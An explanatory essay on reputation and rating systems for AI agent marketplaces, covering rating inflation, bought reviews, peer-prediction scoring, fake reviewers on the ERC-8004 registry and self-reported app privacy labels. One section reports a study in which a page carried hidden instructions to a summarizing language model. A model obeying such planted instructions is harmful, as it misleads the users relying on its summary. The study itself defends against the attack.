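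Some eBay buyers withheld bad ratings for fear that the seller would rate them badly in return, which eBay allowed until May 2008. eBay then barred sellers from rating buyers negatively, and Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the overall quality of the marketplace improved.

Protection from retaliation doesn't stop raters from being kind. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labor market where the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Employers who called the work "terrible" in their written comments gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. By comparing ratings with written comments, Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half of the increase to lower standards rather than better work. Ratings also rose in the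 four other marketplaces for which they had data.

The platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers would never see. These private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars.

After ten months, the platform began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that a worker usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings started to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers had no reason to fear retaliation for a hidden score, so they most likely wanted to avoid hurting the worker's prospects. As low scores become rarer, each one does more harm, which makes employers more reluctant to give them and the ratings less informative.

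### Purchased reviews

Sellers can also pay for favorable reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit people to buy a product and review it favorably for compensation. Because these reviewers do buy the product, a rule that only customers may leave reviews doesn't keep them out.

The team's research assistants joined the groups and recorded about 1,500 products over nine months. In its summary of the work, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, the team reports that the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 and that the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The products also ranked higher in Amazon's search results, and this effect lasted longer than the rise in ratings.

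Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising while they were buying fake reviews, so a rise in sales alone is weak evidence that the reviews worked. Amazon unintentionally created a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. Some sellers happened to recruit reviewers just before or during the purge. They paid people to buy their products, as the other sellers did, but got little or no boost in reviews. Products whose fake reviews survived improved their sales rank by about 16% relative to the products of these sellers.

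The sellers who bought reviews seem to have been mostly low-quality ones. Within eight weeks after they stopped recruiting reviewers, the average rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1, and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, especially for new products. These later ratings mostly contradict the defense that good new products need a source of first reviews and that paying for them is a form of advertising.

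Purchased reviews reduce L in the condition, because a provider that can buy back its rating doesn't lose much by being caught. They also give the operator mixed motives, since fake praise can raise a platform's revenue, at least until customers stop trusting its ratings (He et al.).

### Adding a money-back guarantee

A guarantee makes a provider pay for a bad job immediately. In the two-provider example, suppose A must refund its $5 whenever the task fails. Careful work then earns 50 cents on average and cheap work earns $1, so the gain from cutting corners falls from $2 to 50 cents. If cutting corners has a 15% chance of leading to a report, A now needs to expect only about seven later jobs to stay honest, down from more than 13. The refund also reduces, but doesn't remove, the temptation to cut corners on A's final job, as long as the operator can still collect the money.

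*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui and co-authors, 2016) examined what happened when eBay added buyer protection to a market that already gave badges to its best sellers. The premium for a badge fell, as one would expect, because a buyer who can get a refund has less reason to pay extra for a safe seller. Sellers' quality rose and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, even though a smaller premium should weaken the incentive to build a good record. The study estimates that the market as a whole gained. On this evidence, an agent marketplace should probably have both badges and buyer protection, at least for services whose failures are easy to prove.

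### Paying raters for honest reports

A guarantee gives buyers a reason to complain, but not to rate accurately. Rating takes effort and mostly helps strangers. If an operator paid a flat fee per rating, it would get plenty of ratings, but they would be no more honest.

Paying raters who agree with each other is worse. Suppose a new provider is equally likely to be like A, which succeeds 90% of the time, or like B, which succeeds 60% of the time. A buyer whose task failed thinks the provider is probably like B, but still expects a 66% chance that another buyer's task succeeded. If the operator paid for agreement, this buyer would report a success.

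In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction. The operator uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is. The forecast probability that the other rater will report success is 66% if the first reports failure and 78% if the first reports success, because a success makes it more likely that the provider is like A.

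The operator needs a payment formula under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by stating its true belief. Under one such formula, the operator pays $1 minus the square of the error. If the forecast is 78% and the other rater reports success, the error is 0.22 and the payment is 95.2 cents.

| First rater's report | Payment if the other reports success | Payment if the other reports failure |
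|---|---|---|
| Success (forecast 78%) | 95.2¢ | 39.2¢ |
| Failure (forecast 66%) | 88.4¢ | 56.4¢ |

A buyer who saw a failure expects 77.6 cents from reporting it and 76.1 cents from claiming a success. A buyer who saw a success expects 82.8 cents from an honest report and 81.4 cents from a false one. Both do best by telling the truth, provided the other rater is honest and the operator's probabilities match the raters' own.

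The reward for honesty is only about 1.4 cents, because a single job reveals little about a provider. If the provider offers unhappy customers 50 cents for a good rating, the operator has to multiply the payments by about 35 to outweigh the bribe. Each rating then costs the operator about $15 on average for a $5 service, even if the operator first subtracts a constant so that the lowest payment is zero.

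Honest reporting is also only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone else always reports success, a rater gets 95.2 cents for reporting success and 88.4 cents for reporting failure. If everyone else always reports failure, a rater gets 56.4 cents for reporting failure and 39.2 cents for reporting success. Everyone always reporting success is a real danger, because raters then earn more than the 81.5 cents that honest raters average, and they don't need to meet to arrange it.

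In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh designed a scoring rule that gives no reward for that kind of collusion when raters judge many tasks. The rule rewards two raters for agreeing about the same task and subtracts how often their reports on different tasks agree. Raters who always report success agree every time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

### Peer prediction for a language model's sources

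*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies this rule to web pages that a language model summarizes. Writers want their pages to appear in the summary, so the system rewards them with visibility instead of money.

To score one page, the system drafts a summary from the other pages and splits it into separate claims, so that no author can choose the claims that decide its own score. A language model then determines whether each page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The system compares the page's positions with those of the other pages, drops the page if its score is too low, and writes a new summary from the pages that remain. The average score of page i against page j is:

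2π(1 − π) × αᵢαⱼ × ηᵢηⱼ

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and α is how often a page takes a position. The page's informativeness, η, is the share of true claims it supports minus the share of false claims it supports.

Suppose half the claims are true, and two pages take a position on all of them, each supporting 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Each page then has an η of 0.6 and a score of 0.18. If the author of one page reverses a random quarter of its positions, that page's η falls to 0.3 and its score to 0.09. A page that supports every claim scores zero. Honest reporting maximizes an author's average score, as long as the other pages are informative on average. With enough claims, honest reporting also gives the author about the best chance of passing the cutoff.

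Jiang and colleagues tested the system on about 2,400 questions, using seven pages that a language model wrote for each one. Four of the seven pages were reliable, one was correct but very brief, and two gave a wrong answer. One of those two also contained hidden instructions to the summarizing model.

| Summaries with the correct answer | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
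| Only claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Peer prediction | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The summaries came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model, and a current model might follow the hidden instructions less often. The gain over majority voting is still impressive because both methods used the same model. Scoring cost about seven cents a question, which is far too much for every weather lookup, but an operator could score a sample of requests and keep a running score for each source.

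The team then added four pages that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring rewarded those pages and ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones. Peer prediction scored the four added pages near zero and kept the right order.

Cleverer accomplices would be harder to catch. Suppose five copies of one invented page support half the claims and contradict the rest, without regard to the truth. The copies agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, so each pair of copies scores 0.50. In a pool with ten honest pages like those above, each copy averages 0.14 and each honest page 0.12. The proof excludes this case because it assumes that the pages' positions on a claim are independent once the truth of that claim is fixed. One party writing under several names would break that assumption.

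### When agents do the rating

Agents could fix several of the faults that weakened human ratings. An agent can report on every call, which solves the problem of buyers who leave no feedback. It can also report response times and test results, which don't inflate over the years as star ratings do. An agent also has no reason to spare a provider's feelings, unless its training has made it polite.

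More reports also make subtle cheating easier to detect. If A does poor work on one job in ten, its success rate falls from 90% to 87%. Detecting that drop nine times in ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 950 calls. A user with 20 calls wouldn't notice it, but an operator that pools reports from many agents might collect 950 in an hour.

Agents that judge quality instead of measuring it create a new problem, because many of them may run the same model. Suppose most agents in a market use a model that judges 80% of claims correctly. Every copy makes the same mistakes, so the copies always agree, and each pair scores 0.50 under Jiang's rule, as the accomplices did. An agent whose model is right 95% of the time scores only 0.27 against them. The rule would penalize the most accurate rater in the market, even though nobody has tried to cheat.

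Using different models helps less than one might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made many of the same errors even when different companies had built them.

Sales copy may sway the raters too, so an operator would be wise to hide the listing from the agent that grades the result. Where a judgment can't be reduced to a measurement, the operator could count all agents running the same model as one rater. It would then need to know which model each agent runs, and the audits of inference sellers suggest that it shouldn't rely on the agents' own reports alone.

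## ERC-8004: an open reputation registry for AI agents

eBay and Amazon know which accounts have bought something, and they can delete fake reviews. ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating AI agents, has no operator who can do either. It runs on public blockchains, where anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate one. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and because every rating is public, researchers can check how well an open reputation system works.

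A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single party can change past entries. Users act through accounts called addresses, which anyone can create for free, and pay a small network fee for each entry. Programs called contracts determine which entries the ledger accepts.

### What the registries record

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, for identity, feedback and validation. Anyone can register an agent in the identity registry. The owner receives a token that points to a registration file, which contains the agent's name, a description and links to its services, such as an MCP server or an A2A agent card.

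In the reputation registry, any address can rate any agent, except the agent's owner and operators the owner has authorized. A rating is a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime". The rater may link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it is marked as withdrawn rather than deleted. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating.

The validation registry records checks of particular pieces of work. The provider requests a check from a validator it chooses, and only that validator can respond, with a score from 0 to 100. Since the provider chooses the validator, a buyer would still have to find out whether the validator is reliable.

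The standard leaves payments, scoring and penalties for bad validators to others. Its text warns that false identities can inflate ratings, and its designers expected outside services to start rating the reviewers. The contract can average an agent's ratings, but only across reviewers the caller lists. This is meant to discourage unfiltered averages, but a caller can still look up every reviewer's address and submit them all.

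In early drafts, a customer could rate an agent only if the agent had authorized it, and by autumn 2025 scores had to be between 0 and 100. A group of developers argued in *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, that authorization didn't stop false identities and only discouraged feedback. Authorization couldn't prevent fake praise, because a provider could always authorize its own accounts, but it did keep strangers from posting bad ratings. The version that went live dropped both the authorization requirement and the limit on scores.

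### What the registries held in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
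| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5¢ | 0.42¢ | 0.27¢ |

Few registrations lead to a service an agent could hire. The link to a registration file was missing from 53% of registrations on Ethereum and 37% on Base. On BSC, most files were valid but few listed a service, and 85% of the agents with a usable description had one of two stock descriptions. The percentages in the table count services declared in the files, so the share that worked was probably lower.

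Some of the empty registrations were made without bad intent. A platform called Nookplot seems to have registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Even so, the registration count is a poor measure of how many services are for sale.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues say an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it.

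Ratings can be meaningfully averaged only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers used the number for star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue. If one reviewer enters 1 to mean "yes, it is reachable" and another gives the agent 90 out of 100 for quality, the average of 45.5 is meaningless. Filtering by tag doesn't solve this, because reviewers used different scales under the same tag. Among ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4, but a quarter of the values were 86 or more.

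A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score very far. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants the average to be τ. One rating is enough if its value is:

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The contract would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but it wouldn't help most agents much because they have so few ratings. On each chain, the median agent rated on that scale needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

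Ratings must also come from real dealings. On every chain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Some reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the team searched Base for the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone.

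Finally, faking a score must cost more than the faker can gain. The median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 was the price of one rating, between 0.27 and 5.5 cents. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the cost of the attack there. That total isn't the income a better score would add, but the attack would be profitable if it added more than 0.27 cents.

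If the scores measured quality, an agent registered on two chains should have roughly similar scores on both. The two scores were essentially uncorrelated for the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, although the different scales could account for some of that.

### Who wrote the ratings

A new address needs some currency to pay its first network fee, and the ledger shows who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source, including across chains. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and counted the agents that still had ratings.

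| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents that keep at least one rating | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers are working together, since a company that sent its customers currency for fees would leave the same trace. The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, and gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of them. On Base, the team traced another 80 addresses to one operator. Each address had given ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 addresses had no later activity.

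Much of this activity doesn't look like simple self-promotion. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. Some operators may have wanted their agents or addresses to look active. Whatever the motive, a buyer can't use the ratings, though the study doesn't show that anyone lost money by relying on them.

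### What has changed since May

The registry has grown a lot, but there is little sign that its ratings have improved. *Where anyone was rated*, a running count by ASPERN, a company that sells data on automated finance, showed 2.36 million registrations in early December 2026. ASPERN had counted 941,317 in October, though wider coverage may explain part of the increase. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. On 2 December, ASPERN contacted 2,520 of the computers that host agents, and 369 returned a successful response.

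The validation registry, meant to provide independent checks, was still missing from the main networks in the latest accounts. It ran only on test networks in April, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*. In September, Singh (2026) reported in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, that the developers had withdrawn it to rework how it handles hardware attestation. Buyers who want a check therefore have to arrange one with a separate company.

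### Why cheap names hurt newcomers

In an open registry, a provider with a bad record can also register again under a new name, and better scoring would not fix this. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem in a large population of players who meet at random, leave eventually, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

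The two-provider example shows why. Provider A gains $2 on a job by cutting corners, with a 15% chance of ruining its reputation. If a new name is free and newcomers get the same terms as everyone else, A loses nothing when that happens, so it should always cheat. Cheating is unprofitable only if starting again costs A more than $2 / 0.15, or about $13. An honest newcomer has to pay the same $13, because nobody can tell it from a cheat that has just changed names. At a profit of $1 a job, it needs more than 13 careful jobs to earn that back.

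The dues can take the form of low prices, small jobs or an entry fee. A fee lets buyers trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out honest providers who expect only a few jobs. Friedman and Resnick also consider giving each person a single free name that can't be replaced, so that nobody can escape a bad reputation by changing names. This would require someone to check that each applicant is a different person, and ERC-8004 has no one in that role.

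Owners can also sell their ERC-8004 identities, and the ratings go with them. Being able to sell a good reputation gives a provider who plans to leave a reason to protect it until the end. But the new owner may run a completely different service, which the old ratings don't cover. Singh advises buyers to check for changes of ownership before trusting a record.

### An average and a flow

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no useful reputation score can resist false identities if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on whose they are. An attacker can copy the whole market with false identities that rate one another exactly as the real participants do. The copy of the best provider then has the same ratings as the original, so their symmetric scores must be equal.

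A score can resist this attack if it starts from someone the buyer already trusts. One such score is maximum flow, in which each participant sets a limit on how much it would trust another with. A provider's score is the largest amount that can flow from the buyer to the provider without exceeding any of these limits.

Suppose a buyer trusts two reviewers, Rosa and Sam, with $10 each. Rosa trusts provider A with $6, and Sam trusts A with $8 and provider B with $3, so A's score is $14 and B's is $3. A's ratings average 90, and B has ten honest ratings that average 60. B then creates false identities, each of which rates B 100 and claims to trust it with $1,000.

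| False identities | Cost of their ratings on Base | B's average rating | B's flow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 60 | $3 |
| 31 | 8¢ | 90.2 | $3 |
| 10,000 | $27 | Almost 100 | $3 |

For 8 cents, B gets a higher average score than A. B's flow score doesn't change, because no money can reach the false identities. If Rosa mistakenly trusts one of them with $5, B's score rises to $8, but creating more identities doesn't raise it further. The damage depends on how much trust honest people misplace, which is harder for B to get than new accounts.

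Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average, along with other safeguards. A median prevents one absurd value from deciding the score, but it can be easier than an average to manipulate with many false identities. If B's ten honest ratings were all 60, it would cost 3 cents to add 11 ratings of 100 and raise its median to 100.

The flow score also has drawbacks. It is different for every buyer, so a registry can't publish one number for everybody, and a buyer who doesn't yet trust anybody gets no scores. A new provider scores zero until somebody with standing vouches for it, however good its service is. An established provider can also lower a rival's score by withdrawing its trust in that rival.

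### Proof of payment and deposits

Requiring proof of payment for every rating would eliminate nearly all existing ratings, but it wouldn't prevent cheating. B could create a false identity that pays it $5 and posts a rating, then return the money, losing only network fees. If the marketplace kept 10% of each payment, 31 such ratings would cost B $15.50. B makes $2 on each job it wins by lying in the original auction, so it would recover that amount in eight jobs.

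The rule would also disadvantage some honest providers. A provider that offers its service for free could never receive a rating, and a new provider would need a paying customer before it had any record.

Receipts would also have to identify the agent that did the work. Xiong and colleagues often couldn't match payments to agents, because several agents shared one account or the money passed through an escrow service, which holds a payment until the job is done. Of 669 ratings on Base with an x402 receipt, 668 pointed to the same escrow account.

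Deposits deal more directly with fresh starts. In the discussion thread, one commenter proposed that every agent pay a deposit when it registers, with larger deposits for more valuable work. An agent would lose part of its deposit if independent judges confirmed that it had cheated. Honest providers get these dues back, so a deposit costs them less than a fee, but it has the same drawbacks as a stake for poor newcomers.

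A deposit at registration doesn't affect false reviewers, though, because ERC-8004 doesn't require reviewers to register. Suppose each reviewer had to deposit $10. B would need $310 for its 31 false identities, but at 5% annual interest, tying that up for a month would cost only about $1.30. The deposits would deter B only if somebody could prove that the reviewers were false and confiscate the money. An honest customer would also have to deposit $10 to complain about a weather lookup that cost a fraction of a cent, and few would bother.

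AgentBond, which a two-person team described in a later part of the *ERC-8004* thread, combines deposits with a score based on completed jobs and past penalties. It was running on a test network. A provider can raise its score by hiring itself through false identities and completing those jobs perfectly. The developers say nobody can fake the score because all its data comes from transactions on the ledger, but those transactions only prove that money moved, and the same party may control both sides.

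Xiong and colleagues also suggest counting reviewers with a common funder as one reviewer. This would work well against the groups they found, but cheats who know the rule can fund each address from a different source. Honest customers would also share a single vote if the same employer pays their network fees.

### AgentValve: limiting the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to limit how much money buyers can lose, rather than to produce a better score. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider, and it reserves that trust so that no other payment can use it. The trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or neutral, but is permanently removed if the buyer reports bad work.

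In the example, B could hold at most $3 of unresolved payments that depend on Sam's trust. B might do a series of $3 jobs well and then cheat on one, but after the buyer's report, Sam's link to B would be used up. All buyers share this $3 limit. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. The tests used a prototype with artificial workloads and a network built from Ethereum transactions, so they can't show how real buyers would extend trust.

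A malicious buyer could try to destroy trust in honest providers by reporting good work as bad. AgentValve makes this expensive by requiring the attacker to pay honest providers before it gains any trust, and by limiting the number of links in a path. With a limit of four links, the attacker can destroy at most $3 of trust among honest participants for each dollar it has paid honest providers. Zhang, Luo and Kate constructed attacks that reached this maximum, so a well-funded rival could still do real damage.

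Approving an ordinary payment costs about 4 to 21 cents. That seems reasonable for a $5 job, where it adds 1% to 4%, but it is far more than the price of a typical weather lookup. The system limits only what a dishonest provider can take, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between honest providers of different quality.

A new provider joins by paying a fee to a "TrustRoot", a participant that the system trusts from the start, and the TrustRoot then extends the provider some trust. If that trust is no larger than the fee, a cheat can't profit by paying the fee and then stealing as much as the trust allows. Honest newcomers also pay the fee, and they can take only small jobs until satisfied customers extend them more trust. The protection also depends on the TrustRoots being honest, so someone has to choose them carefully before the open market can start.

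## App stores: labels written by the developer

Unlike ERC-8004, an app store has an operator who can refuse a listing. Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can remove them later. Both also require developers, the providers in this market, to fill in a standard label about what the app does with users' data. A registry for agents could easily copy this format, because every provider answers the same questions and software can compare the answers. But the stores do little to check whether the answers are true.

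### What goes on a label

Apple added privacy labels to the App Store in December 2020. The developer states which of 32 kinds of data the app collects, such as precise location or email address, and why, such as for analytics or advertising. The developer also states whether the data is linked to the user's identity or used to track the user across other companies' apps. An app that collects no data can carry the label "Data Not Collected". Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* describes this information as "self-reported by the developer".

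Google Play followed in 2022 with its Data safety section, which covers 38 types of data. For each type, the developer states whether the app collects it or shares it with other companies, and why. Google tells developers its review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of these answers, although it may act on discrepancies it notices.

Even an accurate label can mislead a reader who doesn't know the definitions. Google doesn't count passing data to a company that processes it on the developer's behalf as sharing. A weather app can also send the user's location to a server without showing this on its label, as long as the server holds the location only in memory and discards it after answering. Without such exemptions, nearly every app would have to declare much more. But users can't inspect the server to check that it discards their data.

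### Labels compared with what apps send

The most direct way to check a label is to run the app and record what it sends over the network. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for 5,102 iPhone apps, using software that tapped through each app for three minutes, and found faulty labels on 3,423 (67%). Most of these apps (3,281) sent data that the label left out, and 1,628 gave a wrong purpose for some of their data.

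The team concentrated on apps that used sensitive data or whose labels already disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole store. However, the software also missed about 40% of the individual faults that four students found when they explored 81 apps by hand. The students found faulty labels on 64 of those apps.

Later tests have found similar rates. Arkalakis and colleagues found that 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented what they did with data, according to *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026). In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each. Of these, 188 (58%) sent data that didn't match the label, the privacy policy or a third document called a privacy manifest. Apple reproduced the findings. Much of the undeclared data was routine, such as the operating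 system version, but it also included identifiers that let advertising companies recognize the same person in different apps.

Of the three documents, the manifest is the closest to what an agent would read. Apple introduced this machine-readable file in 2024 so that automated tools could check apps. Only 84 of the 324 apps had one. In 23 of those, the manifest declared that the app did no tracking, but the app sent data to known tracking companies. A program that relied on the manifests would have been wrong about more than a quarter of those 84 apps.

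None of the violations in the headset study involved raw sensor data. The headset's operating system interprets the user's gaze and hand movements itself and doesn't pass the raw measurements to apps. For agents, this suggests that withholding data from a provider works better than asking the provider what it will do with it.

### Labels compared with privacy policies

Researchers can check many more apps if they compare each label with the developer's privacy policy, but a mismatch doesn't show which document is wrong. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a report for Mozilla, compared the two for 40 popular Android apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. According to Slashdot's *Data Privacy Labels for Most Top Apps in Google Play Store*, Google objected that many policies cover all of a company's products, while a label covers one app.

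Silva and colleagues' data provide a test of that objection. The team found mismatches for 53% of popular Android games and 61% of other apps. On average, a game's label listed only 24% of the kinds of data that the developer disclosed collecting in its policy. Many games shared a policy with other games, but pooling the labels of all the games under one policy raised the figure by only nine percentage points, so Google's objection explains a small part of the gap. Another part comes from policies that list data the app never handles, which protects the developer legally if its practices change.

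Some of the larger percentages deserve less weight. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun and Bello (2026) compared 28 answers per app between the labels and policies of 6,051 Android apps, and found at least one inconsistency in over 90% of the apps. They used a language model to read the policies, with precision and recall between 90% and 93%. If the model misread one answer in 20 and its errors were independent, it would find a false inconsistency in 76% of consistent apps. Errors at that rate would not explain their other result, that about a third of the individual answers disagreed.

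The errors mostly make apps look better than they are. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of Spanish apps, 52% of labels left out data that the privacy policy mentioned, and 25% of policies left out data that the label mentioned. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found the same tendency among 474,669 apps on Apple's store.

### Lies and mistakes

Interviews suggest that many of the errors that flatter the developer are mistakes rather than lies. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps. The developers forgot some of the data they collected, misunderstood Apple's terms, and underestimated what third-party libraries collected, according to a summary in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023).

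A library is code that a developer builds into an app, often to show advertisements or count users. The developer is responsible for declaring the data the library sends, but may have no easy way to find out what it sends. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 library makers gave developers about filling in Apple's label, and found 14 sets of advice wrong, incomplete or vague. One analytics library collected precise locations from 76 apps, although its maker's advice didn't mention location.

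Many developers put little effort into the form. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) surveyed 41 Android developers, and 37% said they didn't sort their data into Google's categories at all. One developer quoted in *Matcha* (2024), a study of a tool for writing more accurate labels, said, "I never care about data collection". Labels also go out of date. Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (*Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, 2026) followed 926,240 apps on Apple's store for about four years and found that fewer than 6% ever changed their labels.

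Alsahdi and colleagues heard from 128 developers by email and interviewed 19 of them. They attribute inaccurate labels more to uncertainty than to intent to deceive. That is probably right for most developers, but those who lie are unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

Some of the faulty labels look deliberate. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that gave "App Functionality" as the purpose for data they used in advertising. They also found 15 apps with false "Data Not Collected" labels that were built by Appy Pie, a company that makes apps for other businesses. One of these apps sent the user's precise location to a server that Appy Pie owned, so the company very likely knew the app was collecting data.

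Other developers overstate what they collect. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), which drew on emails with Android developers, some said they declared every kind of data because Google objected only to omissions. If every developer did this, the labels would be the same and users would learn nothing from them. A store that penalizes only omissions needs something else to discourage overstatement, such as users who avoid apps with long labels.

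Developers profit from mistakes in their labels as well as from lies, so the incentive problem isn't limited to dishonest developers. Many developers in Alsahdi's study valued labels as a way to market their apps as privacy-friendly. A developer that doesn't investigate its libraries can keep a clean label in good faith, but may have to publish a worse one if it does.

A fine could change this if it applied to mistakes as well as lies. Suppose finding out what a library sends costs $500, and there is a 50% chance that it sends something undeclared. If the store catches one false label in ten, checking saves the developer money only when the fine exceeds $10,000. A fine that large would be harsh on small developers, and it would usually be cheaper for the store to run the test itself and send the developer the result. Google already does some of this. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* quotes a notice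 in which Google told a developer it had detected undeclared data and threatened to reject the app's updates.

The threat matters because information alone doesn't seem to change much. *AVP-Inspect* describes sending evidence to the 119 developers with violations whose contact details could be found. Ten replied, and two agreed to change their disclosures.

### What review before publication catches

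Store reviewers pay more attention to fraud and malicious software than to labels. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and a similar post by Google give the stores' own counts for 2025:

| | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Apps stopped before publication | Over 2 million submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
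| Ratings and reviews blocked | Nearly 195 million | 160 million |

Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions and rejected about 22% of them. It cited privacy violations in 443,000 cases, about 5% of all submissions. Developers can resubmit a rejected app, so these figures may count the same app more than once. Apple also blocked about 15% of the ratings and reviews it processed.

These figures omit whatever got past the reviewers, so they don't measure how well review works. Google's totals for 2024 were much higher, at 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts, according to TechSpot. Google credits its defenses with discouraging bad developers, but the totals would also fall if bad developers got better at avoiding detection. The stores could settle the question by having an outside auditor test a random sample of published apps. Apple's figures also don't count the honest developers it rejected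 by mistake, although the OECD's *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud* (2026) reports such rejections.

In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator or a puzzle, and then changed to commit fraud. This figure is a minimum for the number of such apps, because it counts only the ones Apple caught.

In 2021, *The Washington Post* examined the 1,000 highest-grossing apps on Apple's store and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams. These apps had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. An app needs a good position in search results or charts to reach the top 1,000, so the store's ranking probably led some customers to the scams.

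Developers can buy that position. In 2020, Shehroze Farooqi and co-authors studied companies that pay people to install Android apps and perform tasks in them, such as opening an account. They found that these campaigns could raise an app's install count and chart position, and that Google enforced its rules against them loosely. In 2017, Mahmudur Rahman and co-authors reported that about three-quarters of the malicious Android apps they identified had used fake reviews or similar methods to rise in search results. They also found apps that pestered users into writing good reviews.

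### When silence gives a provider away

So far, the stores have required every developer to fill in the form. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a market may not need such a requirement. If providers can't make false claims, and buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, every provider will disclose its quality voluntarily.

Suppose five providers complete 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. Each can publish its true rate or leave the field blank, and buyers pay more for a higher rate. If all five leave it blank, buyers expect the average, 70%. The 90% and 80% providers can therefore earn more by publishing. Once they do, a blank field must belong to one of the other three, so buyers lower their estimate to 60%. The 70% provider then gains by publishing too, and so on down the list.

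| Providers with a blank field | Rate buyers expect from a blank field | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70% | The 90% and 80% providers |
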